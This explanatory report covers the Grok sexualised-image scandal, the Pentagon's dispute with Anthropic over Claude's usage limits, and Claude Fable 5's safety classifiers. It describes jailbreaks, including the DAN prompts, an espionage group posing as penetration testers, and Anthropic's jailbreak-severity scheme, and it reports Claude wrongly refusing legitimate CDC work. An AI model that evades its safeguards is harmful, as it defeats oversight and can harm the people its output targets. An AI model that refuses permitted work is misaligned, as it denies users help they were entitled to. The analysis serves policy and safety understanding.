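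Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a non-profit group in Paris, collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January and analysed about 20,000 images. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026), 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people presented as women. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of the people as 18 or younger. Software cannot reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, and the category includes 18-year-olds, who are adults. The sample also ends just as the surge began, so it probably misses the worst period.

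In ten minutes on 2 January, Reuters reporters counted 102 requests for Grok to put women in bikinis, or about 600 an hour. Some of these requests may have failed. An analysis published by Bloomberg estimated that Grok produced 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, 84 times the combined output of the five leading deepfake websites.

The New York Times estimated that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 8,300 an hour. The Times and Bloomberg figures cover different periods and use different definitions, but they are close enough to make a rate of several thousand an hour believable.

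The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, judged 65% of Grok's images to be sexualised. Its most quoted figure is about 23,000 sexualised images of children. The group took a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million, found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, and scaled up. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and the group may also have misjudged some ages. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, overstates the finding as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The figure is a central estimate, and not every sexualised image of a child meets the legal definition of abuse material.

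These figures are mostly for X. Wired reported far more graphic material on Grok's separate website and app. AI Forensics recovered about 800 items from there, and almost 10% appeared to show photorealistic, very young people in sexual activity. The recovered items may not be typical of other material on the website and app.

### The paywall

X first restricted the feature on 8 January, or 9 January according to some reports, when Grok's account on X stopped making images for people without a paid subscription. This account check limited who could ask, but subscribers could still request the same pictures as before. It may have deterred some people, since a subscription leaves a payment record.

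The Verge found that free users could still edit pictures with X's "Edit image" button or on Grok's own website and app. xAI had closed only one of the ways to reach the same model. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the subscription rule changed nothing and that child abuse material was not a "premium privilege", according to SigmaLive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*.

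By 19 March, ten weeks after the first paywall, xAI had also limited Grok Imagine, the image generator on its website and app, to subscribers. This removed a free way to make sexualised images, but it also ended free access for people who had used the tool for birthday cards or cartoons.

### The block on revealing clothing

On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. This rule addressed the harm directly, but it also restricted honest users. A shop that sells swimwear, or a person editing their own holiday photograph, may want such an edit, and the system cannot easily check whether the person in a picture has agreed.

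CBS News reported on 26 January that verified users on X, and anyone using Grok's website or app, could still make such images. The rule again did not cover the website and app, because X had announced it only for Grok on X. The failure on X itself is harder to excuse. Either the model and its filters failed to detect the requests, or the company had not applied the rule to every feature.

According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters also found that Grok still made sexualised images after reporters told it that the people shown did not consent. The requests themselves included a reason to refuse, so the failure lay in the model or its filters. In June, Wired reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

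### The country block

In the same announcement, X said it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing in countries where such images are illegal. Unlike the edit rule, which dealt with changes to existing photographs, the country block also covered new pictures.

The weakness of a geographical block is that it applies where the user is, but the person in the picture may live somewhere else. If someone in a country without such a law makes a picture of a woman in London, British law has not stopped its creation, and the picture can still reach her colleagues. A company usually infers a user's location from a network address and can get it wrong. X also has to decide what each country's law forbids, and the laws differ on whether they cover bikini pictures.

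### Weak defaults and circumvented restrictions

A user circumvents a restriction only if it would have stopped an ordinary request and the user found a way past it. The DAN prompts of 2022 were circumventions, because ChatGPT usually refused the same questions when people asked them openly. When a model's default restrictions are so weak that an ordinary request succeeds, the user has not circumvented anything.

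Until 8 January, the sexualised images made with Grok's editor were almost entirely the result of weak default restrictions. X had a written rule that, according to a spokesperson, anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. But X enforced the rule afterwards, by removing posts and suspending accounts, and nothing stopped the images from appearing. Images of children may be a partial exception. In early January, Grok posted a message attributing pictures of minors in minimal clothing to lapses in its safeguards. A chatbot's account of its own design is poor evidence, but if the message was correct, some protection for children existed and failed.

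The paywall did not change the default for subscribers, who were using the feature as X sold it. Free users who pressed the "Edit image" button were not circumventing anything, because X had left the button available. A real restriction applied on X from 14 January. It worked badly, but the reports do not show that users needed a trick to get past it. On Grok's website and app, the default remained weak. Of the three measures, only the country block was clearly open to circumvention, by people who disguised their location.

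The distinction affects how much blame xAI bears and how easily it could have fixed the problem. Developers struggle to prevent jailbreaks because they cannot predict every wording, but xAI only had to make Grok refuse a plain request that the company had known about since at least May 2025. xAI could also act quickly when it wanted to. It rewrote Grok's political instructions within days of Musk's complaints that July.

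Vergnolle concludes that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built" in pursuit of speed, edginess and market value. "Never built" fits the evidence better, since she does not identify a specific safeguard that xAI removed. She cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. A lawsuit against xAI alleges that the company left out industry-standard guardrails.

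### Blocks and investigations

On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights. Malaysia's communications regulator suspended access the next day. The Philippines followed on 16 January, citing its Anti-Child Pornography Act of 2009 and Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012.

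The Philippines lifted its block after five days, when xAI promised to remove certain tools, and Malaysia lifted its block after 12 days, when X announced more safety measures. Indonesia restored access on 1 February. Two of the governments obtained commitments, but all three blocks shut out everyone who used Grok for homework or work. It is hard to say how much the blocks contributed to X's worldwide changes of 14 January, because Britain was threatening action at the same time.

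The investigations have moved more slowly.

| Authority | Legal basis | Opened in 2026 | Latest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | Online Safety Act 2023 | 12 January | Open, with no finding; narrowed in October to illegal content |
| California's attorney general, Rob Bonta | State law | 14 January | Outcome unclear |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act, Articles 34, 35 and 42 | 26 January | Undecided on 3 December |

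In *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the British regulator Ofcom says it must establish whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, took proportionate measures to keep users from encountering it, and removed it swiftly. Ofcom can impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site.

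Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's new measures on 15 January but kept the case open. While gathering evidence, it found that some accounts without an age check could reach pornography behind X's age gates under specific conditions. The problem had little to do with Grok, and X fixed it. On 14 October Ofcom set aside, without making a finding, the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content so that it could concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom must issue a provisional notice and hear X's reply before making any final decision against the company.

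Britain's Online Safety Act covers X because people share content there. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, the Act applies to chatbots that let users interact, offer search or produce pornographic material, and many chatbots fall partly or wholly outside it. Ofcom's power is therefore least certain over standalone chatbots, and xAI's own restrictions were also weakest on Grok's standalone website and app.

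The Commission's case concerns X's duties as a very large platform. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Commission is investigating whether X diligently assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions. X also had to send the Commission a special risk report before introducing functions that would critically affect those risks.

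Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Omitting Grok is strong evidence of a poor assessment if Grok counts as part of X's service or as a related system, as she argues it does. If the Commission decides otherwise, a platform could avoid the duty to assess risks by leaving a risky feature out of its reports.

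Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law. French ministers reported the images to prosecutors on 2 January, and investigators searched X's Paris offices a month later. They summoned Musk to a hearing on 20 April, which he did not attend. Irish police had 244 investigations into Grok-generated images by early March, about half of them related to child sexual abuse material.

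Victims have also sued. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, filed a case in New York on 15 January after users made sexualised images from her photographs, including one taken when she was a child. Three Tennessee teenagers sued in March, and the British MP Jess Asato sued in June.

### Musk's replies and the free-speech argument

Musk first reacted publicly on 2 January, when he laughed at a Grok picture of a toaster in a bikini. xAI answered journalists' questions with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies". On 14 January Musk said he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images generated by Grok. Most of the complaints about X had concerned children in bikinis or transparent clothes, so his statement did not address them even if it was true.

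On 9 January, Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that all options were on the table, including a ban on X. Musk replied the next day that the British government wanted "any excuse for censorship" and called it fascist. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the US Congress, called for sanctions on Britain if it banned X.

The argument has some force against banning X. A ban would cut off millions of people who had never used Grok, and a government that dislikes a platform's politics could use the scandal as a pretext. British law takes account of this by letting a court order a block only if it is appropriate and proportionate. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, ruled out a ban on X the day Musk complained.

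This argument is much weaker against restricting the editor. A rule against undressing identifiable people without their consent leaves users free to say almost anything about them. The main risk is to satire. Bouchaud found public figures in 6% of the images he studied, and about a third of the more than 350 people identified were political figures, so a filter that blocked every picture of a politician would suppress legitimate jokes. A filter limited to nudity and revealing clothing would suppress far fewer, and Musk's company adopted one four days after his complaint.

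X also held that whoever writes the prompt is responsible. The user is certainly responsible, but the company may be too, because Grok made the picture and published it under its own account, which is much more than hosting someone else's upload.

### Laws on AI-generated intimate images

In the United States, the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic images made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to offer a way to request the removal of such images. They must take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these platform requirements.

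The removal duty starts only after a victim has found the published image and reported it. At the rate the Times estimated, Grok could have published about 400,000 more sexualised images of women in the 48 hours allowed for removing one. The duty also does not require developers to stop their models from making such images. Because the Act defines intimate images by nudity and sexual conduct, it probably does not cover many of the bikini pictures.

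On 12 January the British government also said it would bring into force that week a law making it a crime to create intimate images with AI without consent. It announced plans to ban "nudify" apps, which are designed to undress people in photographs. In September Ofcom warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of such images.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) goes further by banning the systems themselves from 2 December 2026. It adds two prohibitions to the AI Act. One covers systems that produce realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

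A developer breaks the ban by selling a system whose intended purpose is to make this material. General-purpose products such as Grok face a test with two parts:

- Such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, which users can get without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

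Both must be true, so the test separates a weak default from a circumvented restriction much as common sense does. A developer that refuses plain requests and fixes reported weaknesses has a good defence if somebody finds a new jailbreak, but one that complies with plain requests has almost none. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* shows that members, in their negotiating position, had wanted to exempt systems with effective safety measures. The final text leaves regulators and courts to decide how much protection is adequate.

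The wording may leave out many of January's pictures, though. The ban on images of adults covers "intimate parts" and sexually explicit activity, and it excludes edits that do not increase the exposure of intimate parts. It may therefore not apply to putting a clothed woman in an opaque bikini, though it probably covers transparent clothing. X's own rule against revealing clothing is stricter than the EU's on this point. Canadian MPs instead amended a bill in spring 2026 to criminalise "nearly nude" images, but voted down a proposal that specifically covered transparent swimwear and bruises.

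Large companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the limit for small firms is the lower of the two. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

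Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new prohibition when it had not yet enforced the Digital Services Act against X. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, thought the Commission lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem through platforms. In Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), he explains that he therefore preferred to "tackle the technology behind it and ban it". The Digital Services Act duties at issue in the X case require companies to assess and reduce risks across the whole service, but they apply only to very large platforms and search engines. The ban also covers small apps, including those on which nobody shares pictures.

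### Whether the images moved elsewhere

There is little direct evidence on what Grok's users did after the restrictions. The January estimates come from different methods and mostly stop before 14 January, so they cannot show how far production fell. The number of images on X probably dropped, because free accounts lost the quickest way to make them, but Wired's June report shows that the problem persisted. Irish police investigations rose from about 200 in mid-January to 244 in March, but this does not prove that production continued, since victims may have been reporting old images.

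Other tools were available. Nudify apps had been in Apple's and Google's stores since 2023, and Entrevue reports that people have downloaded pornographic deepfake apps hundreds of millions of times. The Commission evidently expects these apps to remain a problem. On the first day of the ban, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop them from spreading.

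Still, Bloomberg's comparison suggests that much of the activity on Grok was new. If the five leading deepfake sites together produced about 80 images an hour and Grok produced 6,700, most of Grok's users had probably not come from those sites. The comparison exaggerates the difference because it misses images made in private apps and never posted. But many of the people who typed a few words under a photograph because it was free, quick and public would probably not look for a specialised app. Those who did would lose the public reply that made Grok so useful for humiliating someone.

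Determined users are harder to stop because they can run an open image model on their own computers, and its developer cannot recall the copies. The EU ban would apply to a company that built a nudify service on such a model, but authorities would struggle to enforce it against a service operating from outside the EU. The ban probably doesn't apply to a private individual using the model at home, because the AI Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional use. Prosecuting that person is a matter for national criminal law.

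## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses

In late 2025, the US government began pressing Anthropic to loosen its restrictions on Claude. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which software could select and strike a target without a human decision. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, responded by declaring Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

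### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, most of it undisputed. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

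Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its public one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the department had not treated either prohibition as a security risk until the dispute.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new platform for the department's staff. The department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Over the winter its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every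 department contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

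President Trump announced the ban on social media shortly before the deadline. He told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that depended on it six months to do so. He called Anthropic a "woke company", repeating the complaint in his 2025 order on political bias. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

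The formal paperwork came on 3 March, under two separate laws. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Limits in a contract and limits in a model

A van-hire firm can forbid customers to drive abroad, or it can fit its vans with speed limiters. Customers can still drive across the border despite the ban, and the firm may never find out. A speed limiter works without anyone watching, but it also restricts drivers who have a good reason to go faster.

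Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two exceptions. The company hands the model to the department or to one of its main contractors, who run it on their own systems. Anthropic cannot see what officials type, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic has no access to the scores. Judge Lin therefore describes the policy as a "purely contractual limit". If officials broke it, the company would probably find out only from a leak or a contractor.

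| Kind of limit | Who can see a breach | Who can change the limit | Effect on the customer's closed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | The customer, and the developer if someone tells it | Both parties, by agreement | Still binding, but the developer cannot check |
| Refusal learned in training | Anyone who can read the exchange | The developer, by training a new model | Still works, though imperfectly, until the customer installs another model |
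| Safety classifier | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it | Depends on the customer leaving it on |

Training a model to refuse would be a poor way to enforce the two exceptions. Mass surveillance consists largely of ordinary tasks, such as matching names to addresses or summarising messages. A single request may not reveal its purpose, as in the 2025 espionage campaign. A model trained to refuse anything that might contribute to surveillance of Americans would also refuse much of the foreign intelligence work that Anthropic permitted.

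OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a note to staff that the news site The Information published, Amodei called the "safety layer" in that agreement "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just gained from his company's loss. Judge Lin quotes the note but does not decide whether he was right.

Whether such a layer restrains the department depends mainly on who operates it. If OpenAI runs the model on its own computers and controls the filters, it can detect and block a forbidden request, which Anthropic could not do. If the department runs the filters on a closed network, OpenAI has to trust it to leave them on. A clause that only promises to obey existing law protects even less, because "any lawful use" already implies that promise and the limit changes whenever the law does. Hegseth's January order presumably applied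 to OpenAI's contract too, so any limits in the contract have to be compatible with "any lawful use".

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in California over one designation and in Washington over the other. Judge Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the California case continued. On 8 April three appeal judges in Washington refused to suspend the designation challenged there (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The two courts' final rulings differ partly because the laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

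| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other manipulation |
| Bad motive needed | Yes | No |
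| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, two to one |

The department had based both designations on much the same facts. In a four-page memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it has no access to a deployed model, which the department did not rebut. The department then argued that Anthropic might hide a fault in a future version. Judge Lin replied that many technology suppliers could do the same, and that the department tests each new Claude model before deciding whether to install it. In her view, the only remaining concern specific to Anthropic was a loss of "trust", which the department had tied to the company's statements in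 the press.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit relied on how Anthropic trains Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas writes that the company builds in restrictions that keep the model from performing certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted this training as "manipulating" the product because the law covers what a supplier does to a product, regardless of why. Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

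Katsas also wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). His claim is hard to reconcile with Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic could not enforce the policy technically. They can both be partly right, because Anthropic cannot change a model that the department has already installed, but it decides what the next model is trained to refuse.

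The majority pointed to two incidents, neither of which is strong evidence of a refusal in combat. In one, Claude declined some requests in 2025 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov. The refusals were false positives that interrupted legitimate government work, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

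The other incident concerned an overseas operation, which press reports in the court record identify as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive talking to a software supplier questioned the use of Claude in the operation. Anthropic did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei told the department before the ban that the company had no objection to it. Michael himself wrote in a memo that the existing terms "clearly permitted" it.

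According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeal judges asked only whether the department's concern was reasonable. Thin evidence can meet that standard, and the judges did not have to find that Claude would fail. Steptoe also says they resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was involved.

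The majority was also lenient about procedure. The 2018 law requires notice before an exclusion except in urgent cases. The court held that the department's failure to follow the required steps was harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The 180-day removal period makes the claim of urgency less convincing, though replacing software across a military takes time even when the danger is real.

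The Washington ruling could affect many developers besides Anthropic. Commercial developers routinely train their models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading most of them manipulate their products too. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage. She warned that a contractor would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

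### The department's case

The department argues that elected leaders should decide how the military uses its tools. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, filed the only outside brief for the government in Washington. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. Americans can vote against a president over those decisions but have no vote on who runs Anthropic.

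Michael says that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A crew facing incoming missiles could not wait for a supplier to answer the phone. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operations beyond its usage policy. But requiring a phone call for an exception would give the company a say when delay is most dangerous, so this part of the department's complaint has substance.

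The argument gives the department a good reason to buy from someone else, which Anthropic did not dispute. Amodei wrote that the department "makes military decisions", and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The argument is a much weaker justification for a ban covering agencies with no military role, such as the Federal Housing Finance Agency. In court, the government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from all business with Anthropic.

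The government's other dealings with Anthropic are also hard to reconcile with the designation. Hegseth had threatened to use a law meant for suppliers essential to national security. In April 2026 White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its model for cybersecurity, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using it. The department had described Anthropic as a hostile company that might sabotage its systems. That is a much more serious charge than being unreliable for certain jobs, which could be true of a valuable product.

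Some of the department's public claims exaggerate what Anthropic refused to allow. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael told CNBC in November that the company's terms prohibited weapons development. But RedState, a conservative site that called the Washington ruling a significant win for the administration, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic allowed.

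According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in the two uses Anthropic prohibits: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two exceptions would have restricted it little in practice. The department may still have worried about who would interpret them, since "mass" and "autonomous" are both vague.

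### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is mainly that Claude is not reliable enough. Amodei told the department that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations. If a system wrongly classed one object in 1,000 as a target and examined 10,000 objects in a day, it would pick ten wrong targets, and nobody would check them before it fired.

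The department and the judges who sided with it have given some of the best support for this argument. Michael's memo calls AI models opaque and "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box" and Katsas called the model "unpredictable". They treated this as a reason to distrust the supplier, but it is at least as good a reason to keep a person in charge of the weapon.

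But doubts about Claude's reliability do not settle who should judge it. The department tests Claude on the tasks it has in mind and knows far more than Anthropic about the conditions in which it fights. The reliability argument also gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", a reason that does not depend on test results. A private company may refuse work on those grounds, but it is then making a moral choice as well as giving technical advice.

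On surveillance, Anthropic argues that AI makes new things possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold separate records of people's travel, purchases and public posts, but its analysts might have time to combine them into profiles of only a few hundred people. A model could do this for millions without the agency needing any new legal power. Parnell's statement that mass surveillance is illegal does not address this concern, because a clause allowing every lawful use would permit whatever the law does not prohibit. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than an official intended.

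Filling gaps in the law is normally Congress's job, though, and a clause in one supplier's contract is a weak substitute because the department can use another company's model for the same purpose. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Anthropic's refusal therefore protects Americans from surveillance only if its competitors also refuse or the publicity leads Congress to act.

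### The effect on other suppliers and users

Hegseth's order of 9 January put every developer that sells to the department under the same pressure as Anthropic. His remark about other suppliers suggests that they had accepted his terms or had never objected, but he made it while bargaining with Anthropic. Employees of two of those suppliers, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. In the California case, 38 people working in AI told the court that the government's measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

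By the time of the ban, Anthropic had offered to drop nearly all of its restrictions on the department, including some that still apply to the public. The dispute over the remaining two has obscured how much the company had already loosened its military policy.

Civil servants lost a tool that many used for work unrelated to defence. Within about a week of Trump's post, the Treasury had removed Claude and the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended access. The State Department told staff to cancel everything involving Anthropic, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons paused work that relied on Anthropic's models. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about remaining customers.

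Judge Lin's injunction limited the damage. Anthropic had feared losing 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence-related clients and billions of dollars overall in 2026. It nevertheless listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November, and they closed 17% above the offer price that day, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

The designation that the Washington court upheld remains in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises defence contractors to treat it as an active requirement. Mondaq adds that they do not have to remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them in writing to do so. Judge Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the broader measures.

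Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, saying the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

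The military kept using Claude after the talks failed. CNBC reported that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran. By 20 November, Michael said the department was no longer using Claude for "war activities" or for anything else that Anthropic refused to allow.

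## Claude Fable 5: the bypass, the export order and the new safeguards

In March 2026 the US Department of Defense penalised Anthropic for refusing to drop two restrictions on Claude. In June the Department of Commerce forced the company to withdraw its newest model, Claude Fable 5, because officials believed people could bypass its restrictions too easily. Anthropic had launched the model on 9 June. It suspended access for everyone on 12 June, restored it on 1 July with a stricter filter, and began to loosen the restrictions in August.

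### Two versions of one model

Fable 5 belongs to Anthropic's Mythos class of models, which are unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic considered the first of these, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release, so in April 2026 it gave the model only to selected security teams and companies responsible for critical software, through Project Glasswing. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that Mythos was the first model to complete both "test ranges" that the UK AI Security Institute uses to measure hacking ability.

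In June Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity restrictions lifted. Everyone else could use Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with the restrictions in place. Ordinary users got the model's skill at programming, research and office work, but anyone who completely bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5.

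According to Anthropic's launch announcement, safety classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a competing model on Claude's answers (distillation). The classifiers extend the company's earlier work on Constitutional Classifiers. Instead of refusing a flagged request, the system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, and tells the user. A student whose harmless question about cells is flagged therefore still gets a good answer.

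Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure counts whole sessions, so it is not comparable with the 0.05% of traffic that the final version of Constitutional Classifiers refused. Fallbacks were spread very unevenly across users, because Fable 5 at first sent almost every biology question to Opus 4.8. This made Fable 5 nearly unusable for a biologist's work, though a novelist might never notice a fallback. If fallbacks had been spread evenly at a rate of 5%, a person who opened 20 sessions would have had about a 64% chance of at least one.

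Business customers also lost some privacy. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days so that it could look for new jailbreaks and for attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train models on this data.

### Four categories and a safety margin

After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a list of the requests its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block, sorted into four categories.

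| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, malicious software that spreads itself | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing code that exploits a flaw, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
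| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malicious software | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

Anthropic sorts requests by how much they help attackers compared with defenders. Defenders sometimes need to do things on the prohibited list, such as disguising a program to test whether their own systems detect it, but help with these tasks benefits attackers far more. High-risk requests are part of a security professional's ordinary work. GTG-1002, the espionage group that used Claude Code in 2025, had claimed to be doing that kind of work.

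The third row shows the effect of the safety margin. No classifier can separate high-risk from low-risk requests exactly, so Anthropic sets its classifier to block many requests that are probably harmless. This means that someone who gets a blocked request through has not necessarily obtained anything dangerous. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much wider than in any earlier launch. It expected the false positives to frustrate users, but accepted them so that it could release the model's other abilities sooner.

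Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the margin to sort jailbreaks by severity. A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something inside the margin, where behaviour is restricted but not yet dangerous. A narrow harmful jailbreak produces only one specific kind of dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak is the most serious kind. Anthropic expects people to find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones, and thinks that no developer can make a model completely resistant.

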